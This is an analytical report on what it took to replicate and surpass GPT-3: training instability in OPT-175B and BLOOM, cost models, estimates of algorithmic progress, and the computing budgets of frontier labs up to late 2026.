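Meta published a 114-page logbook kept by the engineers on call during training, the most detailed public record of how a run of GPT-3's size can go wrong. According to Lockwood's *OPT-175B*, the run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 on computers rented from Microsoft. At the speed Meta reported, training should have taken about 33 days, so Lockwood estimates that the system was doing useful work only 52–59% of the time.

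Hardware failure was one cause. A single training run spreads over all the GPUs, so when one machine breaks, the others have to stop too. The engineers then went back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model, and lost any training done since. Zhang and colleagues counted at least 35 manual restarts and estimated more than 70 automatic ones, or roughly one restart every 14 hours. They removed more than 100 machines for faults, though the cluster needed only 124 at a time, each with eight GPUs.

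The other cause was loss divergence, in which the loss turns upwards and keeps rising. In a healthy run, it falls slowly, with small ups and downs. A divergence begins when a correction moves the parameters too far. The model's predictions get worse and the next corrections are larger still, so more training does not repair the damage.

The number format made this harder to control. Meta stored the model's parameters as 16-bit numbers, which use little memory but cannot represent very small or very large values. Many corrections are so small that they would round to zero, so the training software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor before it calculates the corrections, then divides the factor out. If a number becomes too large for the format, the software skips that step and lowers the factor. The engineers noticed that when the loss diverged, the factor fell sharply towards zero and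 the outputs of the network's last layer rose sharply.

When training ran into trouble, Meta's team usually returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and continued. They looked for a checkpoint from before the trouble began, where the scaling factor was still healthy and after which the last layer's numbers went down. They had planned a smooth learning-rate curve, but the published chart shows a series of manual changes. Meta's peak rate was also twice the one OpenAI had published for GPT-3, which may have made the run less stable.

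During the run, the team also lowered the limit on the size of each correction from 1.0 to 0.3, which helped early in training. They switched to a simpler optimizer, but progress soon stalled and they switched back. A newer version of Nvidia's software kept the network's numbers smaller and ran faster.

Nobody can tell which of these changes were necessary, because Meta would have had to repeat the run without each one to find out. Zhang and colleagues thought earlier papers had probably left such details out for this reason. Someone copying GPT-3 from its paper could therefore learn the final settings but not what to do when the loss began to rise.

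### BLOOM on a public supercomputer

BLOOM came from BigScience, a collaboration of hundreds of researchers that the company Hugging Face started with French research agencies. The agencies gave it time on Jean Zay, a state-funded supercomputer near Paris. Most of the researchers worked on data, languages, ethics and evaluation. Stas Bekman, the lead engineer, told Cottier that a few dozen people had worked on the modelling, but probably only three on engineering the training run.

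The collaboration also had to stop training from diverging. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that changing the optimizer's settings and limiting the size of corrections did not stabilise a trial model with 104 billion parameters. For the final run, the team used a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, which covers a much wider range of values but is less precise. The older V100 GPUs, which OpenAI used to train GPT-3 and BigScience used for its trial, did not support bfloat16.

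BLOOM's hardware was more reliable than the hardware Meta used for OPT. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports that BLOOM lost one or two GPUs a week out of 384, while OPT had more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period on 992 GPUs. Per thousand GPUs, that is about 4 a week for BLOOM and 20 for OPT. The comparison is rough, because the OPT figure covers every kind of interruption and may come from an unusually bad period.

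BLOOM's training had just begun when DeepMind published its corrected scaling law in March 2022. It was too late to choose a smaller model, so the team added 25 billion tokens of repeated text at the end of training. By DeepMind's rule, a model of BLOOM's size needed about 3.5 trillion tokens, nearly ten times what it got.

BLOOM was trained on text in 46 human languages, so it had less English to learn from than GPT-3 did. Stanford University's HELM project ran the same mostly English tests on many models. BLOOM ranked below the original GPT-3 on average accuracy, while OPT-175B ranked above it. OPT did better on these tests than its users' complaints would suggest, so judgments of how well a copy performs depend heavily on the test used.

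### Who managed it, and what stopped the others

Cottier searched for every model up to September 2022 broadly comparable to GPT-3 and found twelve, most from large companies. DeepMind's Gopher was the first to do better than GPT-3, seven months after it. Few of the twelve were attempts to copy GPT-3 closely. When Cottier asked Leahy about other attempts at replication, Leahy named two, and neither had succeeded. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, independent group, very small company or government laboratory had built such a model without outside partners.

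Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $33 million. Li's estimate of $4.6 million, based on the cheapest rental price, falls just below that range. Cottier put the whole computing bill at about $49 million. For OPT-175B, he estimated $1.7 million for the final run and $6 million in total. He put the core team at 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for OPT.

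Most of the saving came from newer GPUs. An A100 rented for about as much as a V100 but could train up to six times as efficiently. Someone copying GPT-3 could therefore save millions of dollars by waiting two years.

Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle was access to compute, ahead of engineering talent and knowledge. But he also found that a skilled team needs less money, and he expressed this in a simple model:

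cost = base price × K × D ÷ U

The base price is what GPT-3's training would cost on A100s running at full theoretical speed and Google's list price, which is about $816,000. K is the total compute divided by the compute of the final run, so it rises with every failed experiment. D is the share of the list price that the team pays. U is the share of the GPUs' theoretical speed that the team achieves. His three examples work out as follows:

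| Team | K | D | U | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top laboratory with its own GPUs | 2 | 0.30 | 0.5 | $1.0 million |
| Startup with at least four experienced engineers | 4 | 0.35 | 0.4 | $2.9 million |
| Four people who have trained only much smaller models | 5 | 0.63 | 0.3 | $8.6 million |

The least experienced team pays almost nine times as much as the top laboratory. The laboratory's cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 2.1, and its skill in wasting less of that hardware accounts for a factor of 4.2. Skill matters more than the discount, but a company could in principle make up for a lack of skill with a few million dollars.

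The numbers in the table are Cottier's guesses, and the real cases differ from them. EleutherAI reached a U of 0.375, and its K was only 1.5, better than he assumed for a top laboratory. Stella Biderman, who managed the project, told him that the group had already trained several smaller models and talked at length to researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they had "probably got a bit lucky". Cottier's model also assumes that every team eventually succeeds, which is what someone who doubts the money claim would dispute.

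### The case for tacit skill

Beren Millidge, a researcher who trains language models, argues in "Scaling is Subtler than it Seems" that enlarging a network improves it only if the training objective, data, network, optimizer and computing systems all work well enough. Each becomes harder to get right as the model grows. A team that gets one of them wrong may see no benefit from a larger model and conclude that scaling doesn't work. On this account, many researchers before GPT-2 had good reason to doubt scaling, because it had often failed when they tried it.

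One of Millidge's examples is a bug that leaks a little information about the next token into the model's input. A small model may be unable to exploit the leak, so small-scale tests look normal. A large model learns to use it and reaches an excellent training loss, but then fails at writing text, because the next token does not exist yet. Engineers at Meta had similar difficulties, and the engineering conference series @Scale lists the limits of small-scale experiments among the topics of a talk on how OPT-175B was built.

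Millidge presents the essay as practical experience, not a measured result. The essay also supports the methods claim in one respect. Millidge says that researchers have now largely solved the first four problems and that the computing systems are often the hardest part. The main solutions GPT-3 relied on, such as the Adam optimizer and layer normalization, were public years before 2020. Much of the remaining skill was built into software that a copier could download, such as Nvidia's Megatron, which EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used.

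A team could not download the skill of keeping a training run going, but Meta's record suggests that it can be learned. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs in 2024, something failed about every three hours. Automation handled 99% of the 419 failures, according to slides on sam.onl (2026). With OPT, engineers had restarted the run by hand about a third of the time.

Teams new to training large models still have to learn the practical work involved. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open models from Spain, describes a new cluster on which someone had to resubmit the job after every crash. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a lecture for users of its supercomputers, calls preparing the data "the first wall" and warns that retokenizing a two-trillion-token dataset could use up a team's whole allowance of computing time.

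### How far the copies support the money claim

EleutherAI is the clearest evidence that money was necessary. Its members believed in scaling and had the skill to match OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter model, but they could not get enough GPUs to train anything close to the size of the full GPT-3. Meta and BigScience had enough GPUs, and each finished a model of that size within about four months of starting the final run. Neither needed a new network design or private help from OpenAI.

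It is less clear that money was sufficient, because no group of beginners was given the money to try. Meta was one of the world's leading AI laboratories, and Hugging Face's business was language-model software. The skilled group could be very small, perhaps ten people at Meta and three at BigScience, but both organisations already employed such people. A rich company without them would have had to hire them, and in 2021 few people outside the large laboratories had trained a model with even 10 billion parameters.

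The copies also took about two years, which is slow if other labs lacked only belief and a few million dollars. Some of that delay was by choice, since Cottier estimates that Meta finished OPT-175B within about 80 days of starting the project. Meta could probably have started earlier, and it had a reason to once GPT-3 was known to work.

The claim about money, however, concerns reaching the frontier, and by 2022 the original GPT-3 was no longer there. Google had published PaLM, a far larger model, a month before OPT-175B came out, and OpenAI had trained GPT-3 further to follow instructions. When given an instruction, OPT-175B tended to write a conversation that began with it instead of carrying it out.

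## How much of the gain came from compute and how much from better methods

Meta and BigScience used about as much compute as OpenAI, or slightly more, to train models of GPT-3's size, largely because they also copied its method. With a better method, they could have reached the same loss with less compute. Researchers use such savings to measure invention and spending on the same scale. They work out how much compute an old method and a new one each need to reach the same loss, and call the ratio the *compute-equivalent gain*.

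Suppose that the best method in one year needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss, and that two years later a new method needs only 2.5 × 10^20, a fourfold gain in efficiency. If laboratories have also increased the compute in their largest runs 100-fold, the newest model performs as well as one trained by the old method with 400 times the original compute. Because the two factors multiply, researchers compare their logarithms, which add. The logarithm of 4 is 0.6 and that of 100 is 2, so better methods account for 0.6 out of 2.6, or 23% of the progress, and compute for the other 77%.

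The gain from better methods is hard to measure because researchers rarely retrain obsolete designs at modern scale. They have to infer it from old results or small experiments.

### Halving every eight months

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed existing results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on the same Wikipedia and newspaper text. The paper added a yearly improvement to DeepMind's loss formula, so that a parameter or token counts for more in a 2020 model than in a 2015 one. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

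At that pace, methods improved about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, while the compute in training runs grew about a million-fold. Measured in logarithms, compute accounts for 58% of the combined gain. Its share is much larger for the GPT models. Ho and colleagues estimated that more parameters and data accounted for 95% of the improvement in perplexity between an early Transformer language model from 2018 and GPT-2, and 93% between the same Transformer and GPT-3.

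The figure of 22,000 is an extrapolation, and no pair of models in the data shows a gain that large. The analysis also assumes that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high. One of the researchers behind the analysis called his argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. With updated data, the confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

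### Taking the improvements out again

If methods improved by a factor of thousands, it should be possible to say which inventions did it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find them by experiment. They built a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older or alternative version, and measured how much more compute the network then needed to reach a loss of 5.3 nats:

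| Improvement | Gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each sub-block, not after | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer in place of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, a newer way to mark word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| A simpler form of normalization | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05 |

The largest of these gains was already in GPT-2.

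Even these modest numbers overstate the total. Based on the separate results, a Transformer with four of its components in their older form should have needed 3.55 times the compute, but it needed only 1.33 times. Testing one old component at a time also counts how poorly it fits with the newer parts around it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would probably run worse than it did in a Model T.

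### An advantage that grows

That left most of the 22,000 unexplained, so the team tested whether some gains depend on scale. They trained a range of small Transformers and a range of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, the standard recurrent design before the Transformer), all with fewer than 30 million parameters. After subtracting 1.9 nats, their estimate of the loss that no model can avoid, they fitted a power law to each design:

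Modern Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

The Transformer with older components had an exponent of −0.089, almost the same as the modern one. The LSTM's line is clearly flatter, so it falls further behind as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to get within 3.4 nats of the minimum, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5 nats. The extrapolated gap at compute levels typical of 2017 is about 77 times.

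The team then extended the lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, and added the other improvements:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 |
| Chinchilla's split between model size and text | 3.7 |
| Everything else measured, plus an outside estimate for mixture of experts | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two make up 88% of the total on a log scale, since (2.55 + 0.57) ÷ 3.53 = 0.88. The correction of OpenAI's scaling law is in this group because it too saves more compute at larger scales. Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is still 6.5 times the total. Better data, many small improvements, or error might explain the gap.

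The estimate is very uncertain. If the gap between the two exponents is a quarter smaller or larger than measured, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves fixed at a point inside the experiments. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that the LSTM runs stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the conclusion depends on extending a line across five or six orders of magnitude. It describes the result as suggestive and better data as the likely explanation for much of the remaining progress.

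Other replies have mostly accepted the idea and argued about its extent. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from August 2026, cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute, reaching 7-fold in one and 20-fold in the other. Gundlach and colleagues had counted it as a constant factor of 2. Using an earlier version of their figures, Forethought also compares a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025, with compute growing as it did, with a gain of only 155-fold for someone who stayed at 10^18 FLOP.

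### How much more compute did GPT-3 use?

Of the two big items in that table, the Transformer came before GPT-2 and DeepMind's correction came after GPT-3, so better methods should explain little of the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

Based on the estimate of GPT-2's compute from Grover's training speed, GPT-3 used about 165 times as much compute, but other estimates differ. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) puts the increase at about 250 times and calls it the main cause of the jump in capability. Several of GPT-3's authors had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, so they were in a position to know. The 250-fold increase implies 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2, close to what a standard training run of the largest model in OpenAI's scaling-law study would have used.

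The best guess is that GPT-3 used between 150 and 250 times as much compute as GPT-2. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks that larger models do worse on, implies a ratio of 1,200, because it assumes that GPT-2 saw 28 billion tokens, which is only 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP by the 6ND rule. But 28 billion is an estimate of the size of the dataset, and training probably went through the text several times. At Grover's speed, OpenAI's processors would have got through 28 billion tokens in about a day, and the run reportedly took a week.

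### What is left for method

GPT-3 was announced fifteen months after GPT-2. The next table compares how much methods would have improved in that time, under several estimates, with a 165-fold increase in compute. The last row is based on *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026), which trained small models with the published designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year.

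| Rate of improvement | Gain in 15 months | Method's share of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 3.4 | 20% |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 2.1 | 12% |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 10 | 31% |
| Patel and Han | 1.8 | 10% |

These are averages for the whole field, and OpenAI deliberately left most of the field's new techniques out of GPT-3. GPT-3's one change to the network, sparse attention, saves negligible compute at that size, according to *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022), a design study for BLOOM.

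OpenAI split GPT-3's compute between model size and training text slightly less efficiently than GPT-2's. By the corrected version of DeepMind's formula, about 40% of GPT-3's compute was wasted because the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, compared with about a quarter for GPT-2, which was too small for the amount of training it received. Leaving data aside, better methods probably contributed almost nothing to the improvement between the two models, and compute accounts for nearly all of the fall in loss.

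OpenAI also ran something close to a controlled test when it trained a smaller version of GPT-3 with 1.3 billion parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2. This model had nearly the same design as the full GPT-3 and trained on the same 300 billion tokens of filtered text. Brown and colleagues list its compute as 2.38 × 10^21 FLOP, 1/132 of GPT-3's. It got 4.5% of two-digit additions right, while the full model got them all right. OpenAI's improvements since GPT-2 therefore did not produce that ability in a model of GPT-2's size.

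### Whose gain is it?

The split between compute and methods depends on what one compares the models with. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves for the LSTM and the older Transformer, an LSTM would need about 750 times as much compute to match a Transformer trained with GPT-2's compute, and about 4,000 times as much to match one trained with GPT-3's. The Transformer's advantage grew more than fivefold between the two models without any improvement to the Transformer itself.

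Between the same two training runs, effective compute rose about 880-fold when measured against an LSTM and 165-fold when measured against a Transformer. On a logarithmic scale, a quarter of the progress appears to come from better methods if the baseline is the LSTM, and none if it is the Transformer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay from February 2026, calls this way of counting confusing, because a laboratory that adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would seem to keep improving its methods.

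OpenAI's money seems to have gone further because of the Transformer, an idea it got from Google for free. Each extra dollar bought a larger reduction in loss than it would have with the networks of 2016. Some earlier doubters may have had good reason for their doubts, because a researcher who tried the Transformer only at a small scale would have seen a useful improvement of perhaps sixfold, with little sign that it would grow into the thousands.

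### A recurrent GPT-3

Branwen guessed in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that recurrent networks would probably have worked too, and the fitted curves give a rough estimate of what they would have cost. If an LSTM needs 4,000 times GPT-3's compute, it would have cost about $18 billion, based on Li's figure of $4.6 million for the original run. A recurrent GPT-2 would have cost about $32 million instead of $43,000. Varying the LSTM's exponent so that the gap is a quarter smaller or larger gives a range of about $2.6 billion to $180 billion for GPT-3. Even $2.6 billion is more than twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

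The true cost could be higher for several reasons. The prices are calculated as if an LSTM would keep the chips as busy as a Transformer does, which is unlikely because, as Branwen noted, large recurrent networks are harder to spread over many machines. The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, and Transformers probably gain more from long passages, such as the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could read. And if LSTMs level off, as they did in OpenAI's experiments, no amount of compute would have been enough.

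Gundlach and colleagues, however, used a plain LSTM and left out later variants. They found very little research on how to scale LSTMs, whereas many people have spent years tuning Transformers. With similar effort, recurrent networks might have done much better.

An efficiency gain of hundreds or thousands of times decides whether a project is possible. Conviction would not have helped OpenAI in 2020 if the final training run had cost billions of dollars. Branwen may well be right, though, that a recurrent network could eventually have achieved the same results.

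### Better text

These estimates all compare models at equal loss, which is a poor way to judge training data. A model trained on school textbooks will predict textbooks well and forum posts badly, so its loss depends on which text the tester chooses. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether newer models needed less text because their algorithms learned more from it or because the text was better. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data.

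Patel and Han avoided the problem by scoring their models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Between 2019 and 2025, better training text gave a 12-fold gain and better model designs a 3.7-fold gain. For the text, they compared OpenWebText, the public copy of GPT-2's dataset, with a collection that a trained classifier had filtered from a far larger web crawl. OpenAI had taken a step toward this kind of filtering with GPT-3.

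The February 2026 essay finds a similar balance in the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2. Its guesses are a factor of 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms, 6 from cheaper hardware and 2.5 from software that uses the hardware better. Its author admits to having no experience training language models, but the data and algorithm factors multiply to 40, which is close to the estimate that Karpathy's January 2026 run used 1/43 of GPT-2's compute.

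Neither result shows how much the filter improved GPT-3. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's compute, and they suspect that data quality matters less in big models, which can absorb poor text without much harm. Their choice of tests also affected the ranking. EleutherAI's Pile did worse than OpenWebText, probably because its patents, code and scientific papers are little help with everyday multiple-choice questions. Still, a 12-fold gain over six years is a good reason to doubt any account of GPT-3 that gives better methods almost no credit and leaves out the data.

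### Abilities and engineering

Few-shot learning is left out of this accounting for a different reason. A compute-equivalent gain measures the compute saved in reaching a known result, but few-shot learning was a discovery that neither lowered a model's loss nor saved compute. Ho and colleagues also excluded prompting techniques and everything else that happens after pretraining.

Compute-equivalent gain also leaves out much of the engineering. Splitting a network across hundreds of GPUs doesn't change the number of operations, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1, yet OpenAI could not have trained GPT-3 without it. Patel and Han think model research in these years contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable, more than by reducing the compute needed. Their small version of GPT-3 became unstable when they trained it on the Pile.

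## Who can reach the frontier now

Much of the engineering that made GPT-3 possible is now free software, and anyone can download models far better than GPT-3. But the claim about money concerns reaching the frontier, and frontier models are far more capable than they were in 2020. GPT-3's final training run cost a few million dollars. A frontier run now costs hundreds of millions or more, and that is only a small part of what the leading laboratories spend.

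### What the final run costs

The most thorough published estimates of training costs come from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*. They studied 45 models that were each among the ten most compute-intensive at release. For each model, they worked out the price of the chips, servers and network, then counted only the value this hardware lost during the training run, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year.

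On this measure, the cost of a frontier training run grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). GPT-4's run was the most expensive, at an estimated $40 million, though any single estimate could be off by a factor of three or four. If the trend continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

The $40 million figure assumes that the company training GPT-4 already had the machines. Buying them would have cost about $800 million. Since the owner can use the same hardware for the next model, $40 million is the better measure of what GPT-4 used up. But a newcomer would need closer to $800 million before it could start, unless it could rent a cluster.

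Costs have risen faster for recent language models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5-fold a year. That roughly fits its other figures. Training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, and performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Dividing the first rate by the second gives cost growth of about 3.3-fold a year. Over six years, growth of 2.4-fold a year multiplies the cost by about 190, and growth of 3.5-fold a year by about 1,800.

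The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 was for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. An Nvidia H100 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips ran at 35% of that speed and rented for $2 an hour, the cost works out as:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.46 × 10^14) = 1.44 × 10^12 seconds, or about 400 million GPU-hours

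400 million × $2 = $800 million

This is about 170 times Li's estimate for GPT-3 and implies 2.7-fold growth a year, which falls between the two published rates. The real figure may be higher because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pretraining.

### The rest of the bill

On 5 May 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year, up from about $30 million in 2017. Rooprai (2026) also cites an unnamed source who said OpenAI was aiming to spend roughly $600 billion through 2030 (*OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*).

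The bill grew about 1,700-fold in nine years, but it now covers more than research. OpenAI had no commercial product in 2017, so the $30 million went to research. It now has around a billion users, and in 2025 it split its computing about evenly between serving users and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Final training runs take only a small share of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public:

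| Company | Period | Research computing | Share for final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating training data, and models they never released. If OpenAI divides its 2026 bill in the same way, it will spend about $25 billion on research, including about $2.5 billion on final runs. Competing with OpenAI would then cost about ten times as much as its final runs, or twenty times as much for a company that also wanted to serve as many users.

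The size of the final training run has also become a poor guide to progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its yearly spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

An established laboratory can pay for much of its research with revenue from users, whereas a newcomer has to find investors to cover all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing and took in $11.6 billion in revenue (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

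### Anthropic, xAI and Meta

The money claim predicts that a new laboratory with conviction and enough money will catch up. Epoch AI's estimates of how much computing the five best-supplied developers used in December 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of H100 chips, give a rough idea of who had enough:

| Laboratory | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
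| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

They rank differently by model quality. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the general capability index in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

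Anthropic began with little money, but its seven founders, who came from OpenAI in 2021, had a lot of experience. Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, is now its chief compute officer, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the work on scaling laws, are chief science officer and chief architect, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). They had seen the evidence for scaling before almost anyone else. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023, yet in March 2024 its Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' blind votes.

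Anthropic has since become one of the biggest spenders, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. By late October it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). So since its founding it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned, a fifth of what OpenAI expected to spend on computing in 2026 alone. In November it raised another $81.3 billion on the stock market, as CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports. Anthropic shows that a newcomer could reach the frontier, but its founders already knew most of what an outsider would have had to learn.

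xAI is a better test, because it had to buy nearly everything. Musk launched it in July 2023, five years after telling OpenAI that it needed billions a year or should forget it. He recruited experienced researchers from DeepMind, Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, and quickly built an enormous cluster in Memphis. When Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above every other model. This is the best evidence for the money claim since GPT-3, since xAI went from nothing to first place in two years.

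xAI did not stay at the frontier. Half of its twelve founders had left by February 2026, TechCrunch reported, and xAI became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. SpaceXAI now has the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, but it has started renting capacity to rivals. Anthropic alone has agreed to deals for up to $120.5 billion of SpaceX's computing through 2029. A laboratory that believed it could build the world's best model with those chips would have a strong reason to keep them, though renting them out may simply be good business.

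Meta's record is the hardest to reconcile with the claim about money. The company had plenty of money and chips, and had been training large models since before OPT-175B. Its Llama 3.1 came close to the best models of the time in July 2024, but Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025. Meta then spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work, and offered some researchers enormous pay packages to join.

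Meta made neither of the two models that led Epoch AI's index in November 2026, although Epoch AI estimates that Meta's laboratory began the year with about five-sixths as much computing power as Anthropic. A lack of money can't be the reason, but outsiders can't tell what went wrong, and the new team has had less time than xAI took to reach the top.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, seemed to show that a frontier model needed very little money. In December 2024 it announced DeepSeek-V3 and put the cost of training at $5.576 million, not much more than Li's estimate for GPT-3. A month later it released R1, a model trained to reason at length that matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests, and American technology shares fell sharply.

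According to DeepSeek's technical report, the figure covers 2.788 million GPU-hours of training on Nvidia H800s, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also leaves out salaries and the price of buying the hardware. The 2,048 GPUs DeepSeek used would cost about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

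If V3's final run took the same share of research computing as the final runs at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, computing would have cost between $25 million and $58 million in total. That is still cheap, but several times the widely quoted figure.

Li's estimate for GPT-3 has the same omissions, so the two can be compared. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

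6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek therefore got about ten times GPT-3's compute for roughly 20% more money. Better chips account for much of this, but DeepSeek's methods also lowered the cost of a model of V3's quality. Epoch AI singled out three:

- V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters in total, so training took about 1/18 of the arithmetic of an ordinary network of that size.
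- *Multi-head latent attention* compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read. This saves memory, and helps most when the model is answering users.
- *Multi-token prediction* trains the model to predict a further token as well as the next one, so it learns more from the same text.

DeepSeek also stored many of the numbers used in training in 8 bits instead of 16, which lets the chips work faster. The H800 was a version of the H100 with slower connections, made to comply with US export rules, so DeepSeek's engineers had the GPUs exchange data while calculating. DeepSeek needed technical invention as well as conviction and money to produce V3 at that price.

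DeepSeek had all four things a newcomer needs, though in unusual proportions. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, believed in the project and could pay for it from his fund, which had bought thousands of Nvidia's A100s before the US restricted them. His staff were mostly young graduates of Chinese universities, but they had built several smaller models before V3. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

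### What money is slow to buy

Chinese laboratories had been getting around the embargo by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. New US rules now restrict their access to overseas data centers and have helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). Moonshot, the Beijing startup behind the Kimi models, usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

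China's own chips do not yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia built with Huawei's chips has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

American companies can buy the chips but may have nowhere to put them, because sites that already have permits and a large connection to the power grid are scarce. A data center that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for roughly a million homes, costs about $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and takes about two years. The biggest cloud companies planned to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, but Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) judged that the industry still wasn't buying enough computing to meet demand.

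Companies that need computing power quickly pay more for it. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on computing under short-term contracts, which it said cost "significantly more" than long-term ones. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that this spending was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing. Three of its main suppliers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, are also competitors that may want the same chips for themselves.

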